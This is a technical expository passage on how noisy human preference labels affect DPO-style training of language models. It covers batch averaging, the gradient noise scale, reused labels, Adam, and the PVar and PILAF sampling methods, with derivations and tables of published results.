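Real batches usually hold different pairs with one label each. Order every pair so that the more popular response comes first, and suppose all the pairs have the same $p$, $s$ and length of $d$. Let $c$ be the average cosine between the direction vectors of two different pairs, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Comparing the squared length of the average update with its total label variance gives

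$$R^2=\frac{(p-s)^2}{p(1-p)}\,\big[1+(B-1)c\big].$$

At $c=1$ this is the earlier formula. When $c$ is lower, a batch reduces label noise less because its comparisons have less in common. At $c=0$ they are unrelated, so batch size has no effect, and what the policy learns from each comparison is as noisy as it would be alone. At $c=0.1$, averaging 128 labels reduces noise about as much as averaging 14 labels that share a direction.

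### The gradient noise scale

Researchers outside preference learning have long used a similar quantity to choose batch sizes. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) introduced the gradient noise scale. Its simple form is the total variance of one example's gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For repeated labels on one pair, this equals $p(1-p)/(p-s)^2$, which is the number of labels that makes $R=1$.

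The noise scale predicts the critical batch size, above which compute efficiency falls below half its best value. The prediction is accurate only to within an order of magnitude, but the critical batch sizes ranged from 20, for a network trained on images of house numbers, to over 10 million.

Measuring the noise scale requires only gradient lengths at two batch sizes. The expected squared length for a batch of $B$ examples is $\|G\|^2+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/B$, where $G$ is the true average gradient and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance, so two measurements give two equations for the two unknowns. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) uses batches of 1 and 64. For a pair with $p=0.6$ and $s=0.5$, the expected squared lengths at those sizes are 0.25 and 0.01375 in units of $\beta^2\|d\|^2$. Solving the equations gives a variance of 0.24 and a squared signal of 0.01, so the noise scale,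 which is their ratio, is again 24.

Individual measurements are noisy, so *Critical Batch Size Revisited* averages both estimates over 4,096 batches before dividing. It also uses data the model hasn't trained on. Using unseen data matters for preference labels because training on a label moves $s$ towards that label, so measuring on it afterwards would underestimate the remaining noise.

In a preference run, the result includes differences between pairs as well as label noise, and one label per pair can't separate the two. Still, according to the algebra, the noise scale should grow as the model learns. A similar pattern appears in language-model pretraining, where the critical batch size increased during training in the same paper's experiments with OLMo 1B.

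### Fresh labels

Imagine that every update uses a new label for the same pair. A step changes the parameters by $\eta\beta(z-s)\,d$, and the margin's gradient is $\beta d$, so to first order the margin follows

$$u_{t+1}=u_t+\eta_u(z_t-s_t),\qquad \eta_u=\eta\beta^2\|d\|^2.$$

The number $\eta_u$ is the effective step on the margin. On average the margin moves towards $u^*=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $s=p$. Let $\delta=u-u^*$ be its distance from there. The logistic curve has slope $p(1-p)$ at that point, so $s\approx p+p(1-p)\,\delta$, and

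$$\delta_{t+1}=\big[1-\eta_u\,p(1-p)\big]\,\delta_t+\eta_u(z_t-p).$$

The bracket pulls the margin back and the last term kicks it at random. After many steps these effects balance, and the variance $V$ of $\delta$ is the same before and after a step:

$$V=\big[1-\eta_u\,p(1-p)\big]^2V+\eta_u^2\,p(1-p)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V=\frac{\eta_u}{2-\eta_u\,p(1-p)}\approx\frac{\eta_u}{2}.$$

The label probability almost cancels out because the label noise and the strength with which the DPO loss pulls the margin back are both proportional to $p(1-p)$. A pair that splits people evenly produces the noisiest labels, but the loss also curves most sharply there and pulls the margin back hardest. A pair on which 95% of people agree produces less noise and a weaker pull.

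With $\eta_u=0.1$, the margin has a standard deviation of about 0.22. The model probability typically lies between 0.65 and 0.75 when $p=0.7$, and between 0.94 and 0.96 when $p=0.95$. The fluctuation raises the average loss by about $\eta_u\,p(1-p)/4$. At $p=0.7$, this adds 0.005 to an unavoidable loss of 0.61. Averaging $B$ fresh labels in each update divides the variance $V$ by $B$, and lowering the learning rate reduces $V$ proportionally.

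Another way to see the result is to ask how many labels the model remembers. The pull-back gradually erases the influence of old labels. A reward gap fitted to $n$ labels has a variance of about $1/[n\,p(1-p)]$, and setting this equal to $\eta_u/2$ gives

$$n=\frac{2}{\eta_u\,p(1-p)}.$$

At $p=0.7$ and $\eta_u=0.1$, a model that has seen a million labels estimates $p$ only as accurately as a fit to 95 of them. The gradient noise scale is also 95 when computed with the average squared distance between $s$ and $p$ in this steady state. This agrees with a remark in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* that the noise scale depends on the learning rate, which acts like a temperature.

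The cancellation also holds for a whole model trained on many pairs. If $s=p$ on every pair, the covariance of the updates equals the loss's matrix of second derivatives, and the same balance gives a variance of $\eta/2$ in every direction of parameter space that the comparisons constrain. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent with a constant small learning rate, direction vectors that don't change, and preferences that the model can match exactly. Real runs violate all of these to some degree. For example, developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of a run, which shrinks the fluctuations if there is enough time.

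### The same labels again

Repeated passes over a dataset reuse the same labels and so repeat the same errors. If the model trains on one label $k$ times and the margin barely moves, the combined update has mean $k\beta(p-s)\,d$ and a standard deviation $k$ times that of a single update. At $p=0.6$ and $s=0.5$, the ratio of mean to standard deviation therefore stays at 0.20 after three passes, whereas three fresh labels would raise it to 0.35.

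With more passes, the model learns the recorded label and not the preference behind it. For a pair with one label, the recorded share of votes is 0 or 1, whatever $p$ is. If the label is 1, every update raises the margin by $\eta_u(1-s)$. These steps get smaller but never reach zero, so the margin grows without limit. Treating the steps as continuous and starting from $u=0$, one gets

$$u+e^u=1+\eta_u t$$

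after $t$ updates, so that $u$ eventually grows like $\log(\eta_u t)$. With $\eta_u=0.1$:

| Updates on the same label | Margin $u$ | Model probability $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 |

If the true probability is 0.7 and the recorded label is 1, the model's predicted probability passes 0.7 after about 22 updates and keeps rising. For 30% of pairs with this true probability, the recorded label is 0, and the margin tends toward minus infinity instead.

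Azar and colleagues based their case for IPO on this problem. If people always prefer one response, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy gives the other response zero probability however strong the KL penalty is. The penalty therefore has less effect as preferences become more certain. They add that a small dataset makes uncertain preferences look certain. A response that 80% of people prefer wins all the votes in a sample of three 51% of the time, and a single vote is always unanimous.

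They also suggest that the older pipeline may suffer less than DPO because its reward model, in practice, stops short of the infinite gap, so the policy trained on it stays closer to the reference.

IPO limits the margin by setting a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$ for the difference between the log-ratios. The update coefficient, given in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), is zero at that target, and further passes over the label would bring the policy back if it overshot. With $\beta=0.1$ the target is 5. At $p=0.7$, averaging over many labels would give a difference of 2, but reusing a single label moves the difference toward 5, which is two and a half times too large, or, 30% of the time, toward $-5$, which has the wrong sign. IPO limits this error but doesn't correct it, and the limit is loose when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.01$ the target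 is 50, which multiplies the odds between the two responses by $e^{50}$.

In practice, DPO training does not run indefinitely. A run of one to three passes stops near the top of the table, at least for a pair that shares nothing with other pairs. Azar and colleagues list early stopping as a remedy.

Shared parameters also limit the noise. If ten pairs push the parameters along the same line and each has one label, training fits the fraction of the ten labels that favor each direction. At $p=0.7$, all ten labels agree less than 3% of the time. The labels on similar summaries therefore tend to counteract an unlucky label on one summary.

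This restraint weakens as the model gets larger. A language model has far more parameters than a preference dataset has pairs, so the direction vectors can easily be linearly independent. If they are, some change to the parameters raises the margin of every recorded winner at once, and prolonged training can fit all the labels, including the wrong ones. Sharing therefore mostly slows the growth of the margins and helps the model learn common patterns sooner than the accidents of individual labels. That may be enough to limit how much noise the model fits when training makes only a few passes over the data.

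Choosing when to stop is hard, though, because pairs don't all reach a bad solution at the same time, as *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out. The paper analyses a toy policy that ignores word order, and shows that DPO can move probability away from the preferred text towards sequences made only of the tokens that most distinguish preferred from rejected text. A developer who stops early enough to avoid this on pairs with similar responses may leave the model undertrained on pairs whose responses differ more.

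The loss on held-out comparisons isn't a reliable guide either. In the training curves of *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses went with better win rates. One reason may be that the logistic loss penalizes overconfidence heavily. A model with $s=0.99$ on pairs where $p=0.7$ ranks every pair correctly, yet its average loss is 1.39, twice that of a model that gives every pair 0.5. Developers can compare win rates by having a judge evaluate samples from saved checkpoints, though this takes time and money. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that early stopping isn't an option because developers can't monitor the win rate during training.

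### A large dataset with a third of its labels changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested how well a reward model learns from noisy labels in a single pass over the data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human population. It scored 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers grouped these responses into 300,000 pairs. In the clean version, the label always favoured the response with the higher score. In the noisy version, they drew each label once from the Bradley-Terry model and kept it fixed, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the clean version.

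This is a lot of noise by human standards. If the more popular response wins 66.4% of the time on average, two independently drawn labels agree on between 55% and 66% of pairs, depending on how $p$ varies across pairs. The InstructGPT labellers agreed more often than that. However, Bradley-Terry noise mostly reverses labels on near-equal pairs, where a wrong label reduces reward only slightly.

Aouad and colleagues trained smaller reward models on increasing amounts of data, used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and scored the picks with the large model. Their theory predicts that the peak reward grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. With clean labels the curve fitted well, with an $R^2$ of 0.989 to 0.992 for models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Noisy labels lowered $R^2$ to between 0.947 and 0.963, and a plain logarithm fitted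 marginally better for the smaller model, so noise makes the exact form of the law harder to identify.

These $R^2$ values show that adding comparisons kept helping in much the same way. They don't measure how much the noise reduced reward, because $R^2$ describes the shape of a curve, not its height.

In the proof for noisy labels, each response faces many opponents, and its share of wins averages out the noise. In the experiment, each response appeared in just one pair, so labels could correct one another only through the reward model's shared parameters. Those shared parameters also limit the influence of reused labels, but the experiment doesn't test reuse, since each model saw its data once, in batches of 600 comparisons. It also doesn't involve human labels or a trained policy.

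### Training in rounds

In iterative DPO, the policy generates new responses after each round, a judge labels them, and the latest policy becomes the reference for the next round. Changing the reference resets every margin to zero and every model probability to one half, so the average update for a pair the policy has already learned jumps from 0 back to $\beta(q-\tfrac12)\,d$.

If the same pair returned in every round and each round ran to convergence, each round would add $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ to the margin measured from the original reference. At $q=0.7$, the margin would reach 2.5 after three rounds, a model probability of 0.93. The policy therefore becomes overconfident even when the labels are recorded perfectly. Random errors also accumulate, because nothing pulls the policy back to the original reference. If the errors are independent, they grow with the square root of the number of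 rounds, more slowly than the signal, which grows linearly.

Fu and Xue (*TPMM-DPO*, 2026) ran three such rounds with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They started with human comparisons, used a reward model as the judge in later rounds, and reversed a fixed share of the labels at random. The win rates below are against the model before preference training, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano. The last column gives $1-2\varepsilon$, the factor by which flips multiply the average update at $s=0.5$.

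| Flip rate $\varepsilon$ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | $1-2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | −0.4 |

In the first round, the results closely match the algebraic prediction up to a flip rate of 0.5. Without added flips, the model gained 8.2 points over an even split. It kept 83% of that gain at a flip rate of 0.1 (80% predicted) and 37% at a flip rate of 0.3 (40% predicted).

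The flip rate of 0.7 in the bottom row reverses the signal, because most labels then favour the worse response. Three rounds of training on these labels consistently teach the model to write worse responses, although Fu and Xue cite the row as evidence that noise accumulates and grows over rounds.

The row for a flip rate of 0.5 is a better test of accumulating noise, because its labels carry no information. After three rounds the model scored about 1.5 points lower than after the first, which is within chance for a test set of 1,000 prompts, where a win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Pure noise did little harm here. At flip rates of 0.1 and 0.3, scores fell by around two points in the third round. These drops are more interesting because the noise-free model was still improving, but they aren't much larger than chance either.

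To make training steadier, Fu and Xue replace the reference model with a weighted average of the models from earlier rounds. This raised the third-round win rate from 59.7% to 68.4% at a flip rate of 0.1, and from 63.9% to 70.8% with no flips, so most of the benefit probably has little to do with noisy labels. Perhaps a reference model that lags behind the policy limits the overconfidence caused by resetting the margins.

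### What Adam does to the average step

Most of the algebra so far assumes plain gradient descent, but language models are usually trained with Adam or a similar optimizer. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square. It moves the parameter by the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. Label variance therefore changes the average step under Adam, because it enters the denominator, whereas it has no effect on the average step under plain gradient descent.

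Consider again $B$ labels that share one direction. The average coefficient has mean $\beta(p-s)$ and mean square $\beta^2[(p-s)^2+p(1-p)/B]$. If both running averages have settled, $\beta$ and the size of $d$ cancel, and as a fraction of the step that Adam would take without noise, the average step is

$$\frac{|p-s|}{\sqrt{(p-s)^2+p(1-p)/B}}=\frac{R}{\sqrt{1+R^2}}.$$

With $s=0.5$ and one label per update, the square root is one half and the fraction is $|2p-1|$. On average, a pair with $p=0.6$ moves the parameters a fifth as far as a unanimous pair does.

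Plain gradient descent gives the same fifth, since its average coefficient is $0.1\beta$ against $0.5\beta$. The two methods part ways when batches grow.

| $p$ | Plain gradient descent, any $B$ | Adam, $B=1$ | Adam, $B=24$ | Adam, $B=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With 128 labels in a batch, Adam learns a narrow preference almost as fast as a unanimous one. A constant flip rate multiplies the average gradient by $1-2\varepsilon$, and Adam largely undoes this reduction if the batch is big enough. Training still settles at $s=q$, so Adam restores the speed of learning but not the strength of the true preference.

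The result of $\eta_u/2$ no longer holds near that resting point. Adam's denominator is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ there, so Adam takes relatively larger steps on clear preferences. With a single pair, the margin's variance is 2.3 times as large at $p=0.95$ as at $p=0.5$.

These figures assume that $s$ and $d$ change slowly compared with Adam's memory. At common settings, the memory of the squared-gradient average is around a thousand updates, which is longer than many DPO runs. The figures also leave out weight decay and the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator. The most unrealistic assumption is that all labels share one direction. In practice, thousands of different comparisons affect each parameter, and the variation between them also enters the denominator. If this variation dominates, extra label noise changes Adam's average step very little.

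### Other sources of noise

How much of a batch's variance comes from labels is hard to read off a training run. In the split between direction and weight that Li and colleagues use, with $w$ for the weight and $g$ for the winner-first direction, the variance per example is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[w]^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Var}(g)+\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w).$$

A larger batch divides both parts of the variance by the same factor. The formula is exact if $w$ and $g$ are independent, but a random label determines both. For a single pair with $p=s=0.95$, the formula underestimates the variance by about 15%. Li and colleagues found that the variance of gradient length rose by a factor of about 3 from the simplest prompts to the most complex, and by a factor of less than about 2 along their scale for how distinguishable the responses were. Prompt complexity can therefore affect this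 variance more than the clarity of the preference does.

Sampled reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer, also add noise. In *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, switching reasoning on multiplied the variance of a response's log-probability by 10.2, 3.7 and 1.2 in three models. The paper's proposed remedy, BVPO, averages the usual gradient with one computed from answers written without reasoning. For fixed data, the second gradient doesn't depend on sampled traces, so weighting the two equally cuts the variance from trace sampling to a quarter. However, the combined gradient has a different expected value from the usual one, because answers written without reasoning don't represent the model's normal behaviour.

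BVPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, by 7.8, 2.2 and 1.7 points when the same three models reasoned. The gains follow the same order as the variance ratios, which fits the explanation. But BVPO also trains on a second set of comparisons, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. The third model gained 6.3 points when it answered without reasoning, a mode DPO's training data didn't cover. Neither gradient removes label noise, since both rely on recorded preferences.

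*LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies DPO to LLaDA, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Calculating the exact log-probability of a response is impractical, so DPO has to use an estimate, made by masking random tokens and checking how well the model predicts them. The variance of the batch loss therefore comes partly from the choice of preference data and partly from these estimates, and the paper derives a similar split for the gradient.

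Unlike label noise, this noise changes the average update. The label enters the update coefficient linearly, so unpredictable labels leave the average at $\beta(p-s)\,d$. The estimated margin enters through the logistic function, which is nonlinear, so its errors don't cancel. With one random mask per estimate, the estimated margin had a variance of 44. If the errors are roughly normal, a true margin of 2 would then give an average model probability of about 0.6 instead of 0.88, so training would keep increasing the margin on a pair the model had already learned.

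Eight masks cut the margin's variance to 1.0 and the gradient's estimation variance from 13.0 to 1.6, but took about eight times as much computation. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 80.1% to 83.3%. Using the same masks for the policy and the reference also makes their errors largely cancel. Without this sharing, at four masks, the margin's variance rose from 2.2 to 2,184 and the gradient's from 2.5 to 10.6. Even a fourfold rise in gradient variance can have little visible effect on the finished model. Without sharing, GSM8K accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, and the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 13.9 to 15.6.

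## Is a high-variance comparison worth more or less?

In the calculations so far, label variance is a drawback because averaging it away takes more labels, larger batches or smaller steps. In experimental design, the same variance is useful. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) recommends asking people about pairs whose outcome is hard to predict. It gives the analogy of chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player.

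Some training research gives the opposite advice. In *GapPO*, Chang, Sun and colleagues weight each pair by the gap between its two quality scores, so a pair scored 4.8 and 1.2 counts twelve times as much as one scored 3.2 and 2.9. They argue that close pairs dilute the signal with annotator noise, and they report better results than four other methods on UltraFeedback. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* recommends prompts with high preference variance (PVar), which is closer to the opposite of Shen and colleagues' advice, although the two sound similar.

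### What one label reveals

Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown number. Let the unknown be the true reward gap $\Delta$, so that $p=\sigma(\Delta)$. The derivative of the label's log-probability with respect to $\Delta$ is $z-p$, and the Fisher information is the average square of this derivative:

$$I=\mathbb{E}\big[(z-p)^2\big]=p(1-p).$$

The information a label gives about the reward gap equals the label's variance, $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at $p=0.5$, 0.09 at $p=0.9$ and 0.0099 at $p=0.99$. It therefore takes about 25 labels on a pair with $p=0.99$ to learn as much about the gap as from one label on an evenly split pair.

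Variance that comes from recording errors is different. With a known flip rate $\varepsilon$, the information about $\Delta$ becomes

$$I=\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,[p(1-p)]^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

Randomly flipping a tenth of the labels leaves 64% of the information at $p=0.5$, 39% at $p=0.9$ and 7% at $p=0.99$. On clear pairs, where $p$ is near 1, the flips raise the variance of the recorded label but lower its information. High variance is therefore a sign of an informative comparison only when it comes from people's judgements.

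The two responses also have to differ for a label to be informative. For a reward that is linear in features of the text, one label adds $p(1-p)\,aa^\top$ to the information about the weights, where $a$ is again the difference between the two responses' features. Two identical responses have $p=0.5$ and $a=0$, so comparing them reveals nothing, as *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes. Shen and colleagues therefore prefer D-optimality, which scores a batch by the determinant of its total information and so favors variety as well as uncertain outcomes. They tested eight selection rules on two datasets with three language models and report that classical experimental design methods of this kind performed best.

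### Two variances that add up to a quarter

When the two responses come in random order, the average label variance and PVar add up to a quarter: $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]+\mathrm{Var}(p)=\tfrac14$. If people split evenly on every pair for a prompt, the average label variance is 0.25 and PVar is 0. If each pair instead contains a better and a worse response, so that $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the order, the average label variance is 0.09 and PVar is 0.16.

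| Prompt | Average label variance | PVar | Systematic share of the first DPO update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair has $p=0.5$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9, equally often | 0.09 | 0.16 | 64% |

The last column follows from the identity. At $s=0.5$, every label gives a squared update coefficient of $\beta^2/4$. The average coefficient on each pair contributes $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$ of this, so the systematic share is four times PVar and the rest is label noise. If both terms are computed from the same probabilities, choosing prompts with high PVar means choosing prompts with low average label variance.

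(Independent sampling would rarely produce the second prompt exactly. A policy that writes a good and a bad response equally often pairs two of the same kind half the time, which lowers PVar to 0.08 and raises the label variance to 0.17.)

In practice, the probabilities used to estimate PVar differ from people's. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* estimates PVar by generating five responses to a prompt, scoring them with a reward model and converting the score differences into probabilities. An overconfident reward model would put these probabilities near 0 and 1, giving a PVar close to 0.25 even if people were evenly split on every pair. The identity holds for the model's probabilities, but it can be used to infer human label noise only if those probabilities match people's.

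### How big is the gap, or which response is better?

Even after this clarification, one kind of advice still favours pairs with an uncertain label and the other favours pairs with a predictable one. Much of this conflict comes from different aims. The table compares a pair with a narrow preference and a pair with a clear one.

| Aim | Labels needed at $p=0.55$ | Labels needed at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
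| Estimate the reward gap with a standard error of 0.3 | 45 | 124 |
| Estimate the reward gap to within a tenth of its size | about 10,000 | about 230 |
| Have the majority pick the more popular response 95% of the time | about 270 | 3 |

Only the first row favours the uncertain pair. The second differs because the reward gap is 0.2 at $p=0.55$ and 2.2 at $p=0.9$, so estimating the gap to within a tenth of its size requires much more precision for the narrow preference. For this relative precision, the relevant information is $\Delta^2p(1-p)$, which is largest at a gap of about 2.4, or $p\approx0.92$. The same expression applies to a reward with a single feature whose weight is unknown, so Fisher information doesn't always favour even splits.

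The third row shows why a training method can do well with clear pairs. A mistake about which response is better is less likely on such pairs, and it loses more reward, 2.2 units at $p=0.9$ compared with 0.2 at $p=0.55$.

The exact size of a large gap may also matter little to the final policy. Suppose the reference model writes both responses equally often and $\beta=0.1$. At a gap of 2.2, the optimal policy almost always writes the better response, and it would do the same at 1.9 or 2.5. At a gap of 0.2, it should write the better response 88% of the time, but an error of 0.3 could lower this to 27% or raise it to 99%.

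The chess analogy works because everyone already knows which player is the champion. If we know only that one of two strangers is a champion, a single game nearly settles which one. Likewise, if a reward gap is equally likely to be $+2.2$ or $-2.2$, one label supplies 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to identify its sign. If the gap is $\pm0.2$ instead, one label supplies 0.007 bits. Fisher information measures how much a label helps with small corrections to an estimate that is already near the truth, but the sign often still has to be learned early in training.

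A model probability near one half can mean that people are split or that the model hasn't learned what they prefer. At DPO's first step, for example, $s=0.5$ for every pair. Entropy sampling, one of the rules that Shen and colleagues tested, selects pairs with a predicted probability near one half, so it would keep selecting true ties, pairs on which people are evenly split. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) selects pairs whose labels should reveal the most about the model's parameters. It can skip a tie that the model has already learned, but it needs a model that represents uncertainty about its parameters.

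### What the PVar theorem shows

The main theorem in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* bounds the average DPO gradient for one prompt:

$$\|\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}\|\le 8\beta L\gamma\cdot\mathrm{PVar}^{1/3}.$$

$L$ is the maximum response length, and $\gamma$ limits how strongly the model's parameters affect its logits, the numbers it converts into token probabilities.

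The proof splits pairs by whether their preference probability lies within a distance $c$ of one half. If all the probabilities were one half, every pair would have the same weight and the gradients would cancel on average. Pairs within the distance $c$ therefore contribute at most $4\beta L\gamma c$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its mean, shows that at most a fraction $\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$ of pairs lie further away, and these contribute at most $4\beta L\gamma\,\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$. Choosing $c$ to minimise the sum gives a bound proportional to the cube root of $\mathrm{PVar}$.

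The proof draws both the "winner" and the "loser" from the current policy and computes PVar from the policy's own model probabilities $s$, so it uses no human labels. When the policy equals the reference, every $s$ is one half and PVar is zero. The theorem would then make the gradient zero, and DPO could never start training. But the average first update is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[(p-\frac12)d]$, which usually isn't zero if people prefer some responses to others.

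A sound version for the first step is easy to derive. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\big\|\beta\,\mathbb{E}[(p-\tfrac12)d]\big\|\le\beta\sqrt{\mathrm{PVar}}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|d\|^2},$$

with PVar now computed from people's probabilities. So the paper's intuition is right at the first step, provided that the probabilities describe the labels.

An upper bound doesn't show that prompts with high PVar produce large gradients, since the updates from different pairs may cancel. It also doesn't show that larger gradients make a better model. Individual updates can be large even when the average gradient is small, since label noise still moves the parameters on a prompt with zero PVar.

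A second theorem replaces the policy's PVar with the reward model's estimate and adds error terms. One error term is twice the largest disagreement between the policy's implied reward and the reward model's score. PVar can't exceed 0.25, so a disagreement of 0.125 on a single response makes the bound no tighter than one that holds for every prompt. The theorem therefore gives little support to the selection method, and the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

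### What the PVar experiments show

The experiments compared training on the half of the prompts with the highest PVar, a random half and the half with the lowest. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and prompts | Highest PVar | Random | Lowest PVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
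| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The paper reports standard errors of 1 to 2 points, so most individual differences are weak evidence, but the order is the same in every row. The benefit can't come from avoiding label noise, because there was none. A reward model scored the generated responses, and training always used the highest-scoring one as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser.

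PVar also had a win rate 1 to 2 points higher than choosing prompts by the largest reward gap between any two responses, across two datasets and three sizes of reward model. According to the paper, this advantage widens with the smallest, least reliable reward model, but in its reported results the advantage was not largest with the smallest model on either dataset.

The most striking result comes from UltraFeedback's original labels, which the paper describes as human annotations. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest PVar gave a win rate of 37.0%, while training on the whole dataset peaked at 36.5%. The difference is well within the error, so a tenth of the data did about as well as all of it. It is unclear whether selecting prompts by PVar explains this, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained on a random 10%. Using PVar to reduce the number of labels also requires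 a good reward model before the labels exist.

### Choosing which responses to compare

A developer can also change how the policy writes the responses that people compare. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, start from a mismatch between DPO's updates and its goal. On responses from the current policy, the gradient of the true objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, is $\frac12\mathbb{E}[(\Delta-u)\,d]$. It weights each pair by the error in the margin. DPO weights the pair by the error in the probability, and when the two margins are close,

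$$p-s\approx s(1-s)(\Delta-u).$$

The factor $s(1-s)$ makes DPO correct confident predictions too slowly. One remedy is to sample each pair with a frequency proportional to the inverse of that factor, which happens to have a convenient form:

$$\frac{1}{s(1-s)}=2+e^{u}+e^{-u}.$$

The constant 2 corresponds to drawing both responses from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. The exponentials correspond to drawing one response from a policy proportional to $\pi_\theta e^{\hat r_\theta}$ and the other from one proportional to $\pi_\theta e^{-\hat r_\theta}$, where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implied reward. One response then tends to have a high implied reward and the other a low one.

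The practical version uses ordinary pairs half the time and these more contrasting pairs the other half. For a contrasting pair, it samples each token of one response using the logits $(1+\beta)h_\theta-\beta h_{\text{ref}}$ and each token of the other using $(1-\beta)h_\theta+\beta h_{\text{ref}}$, where $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the logits of the current policy and the reference. Generation takes about one and a half times as much computation as usual, and the number of labels stays the same.

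Relative to pairs with $s=0.5$, pairs with $s=0.9$ are 2.8 times as frequent under the exact scheme as under ordinary sampling. The scheme therefore samples pairs with predictable labels more often, even though Feng and colleagues also derive the Fisher information of a comparison and conclude that feedback is most informative when the responses are of similar quality. The scheme distributes information according to its effect on the objective, so it includes more clear pairs to make up for the low information each one provides.

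In the experiments, a reward model replaced the human labellers. Vanilla sampling takes both responses from the current policy. Best-of-8 takes the best and worst of eight responses, ranked by the implied reward. The hybrid method takes one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and also changes the loss. $J$ is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence. In the iterative setting, the policy generates all the responses for a round before training on them. In the online setting, it generates new ones at every step.

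| Method | Iterative: reward | KL | $J$ | Online: reward | KL | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

PILAF has the best $J$ in both settings. In the online setting, its reward is almost the same as vanilla sampling's, and its $J$ is better mainly because the policy stays closer to the reference. Feng and colleagues report an online $J$ of −8.96 for the hybrid method, which doesn't match that method's reward and KL divergence. The results don't include the spread over repeated runs.

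Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse a very similar mixture. They first assume that the preference probability of every pair is known exactly and that each response has its own parameter. After $T$ updates, the error in the margins is at most $0.588^T$ with uniform sampling and at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$ with the mixed sampler. After five updates, these bounds are 0.07 and about $2\times10^{-7}$. The mixed sampler is much faster because dividing out the slope of the logistic curve removes most of the error in one step, much as Newton's method does.

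Noise removes most of this advantage. When the gradients are random, Shi and colleagues prove only that the mixed sampler quickly brings the error down to about 14 times the noise scale. They have no corresponding lower bound for uniform sampling. The theory therefore shows how quickly the error falls to a level set by the noise, but not that a better sampler lowers that level.

Their language-model experiments don't test label noise either, because they use soft labels computed from a reward model's scores. On the Safe-RLHF dataset, the final win rate on test prompts was 73.3% for vanilla DPO, 78.3% for DPO on responses from the current policy and 80.7% for the mixed sampler. Using the policy's own responses accounts for about two-thirds of the mixed sampler's gain over vanilla DPO. On a second dataset, the mixed sampler was 0.9 points better than ordinary on-policy sampling, which is less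 than the spread between runs.

Another reason to sample good responses is unrelated to variance. Kim and colleagues point out that DPO's loss doesn't constrain the policy on responses that never appear in the data. A precise estimate of the gap between two poor summaries may not help the policy generate a good one.

### When the rewards barely vary

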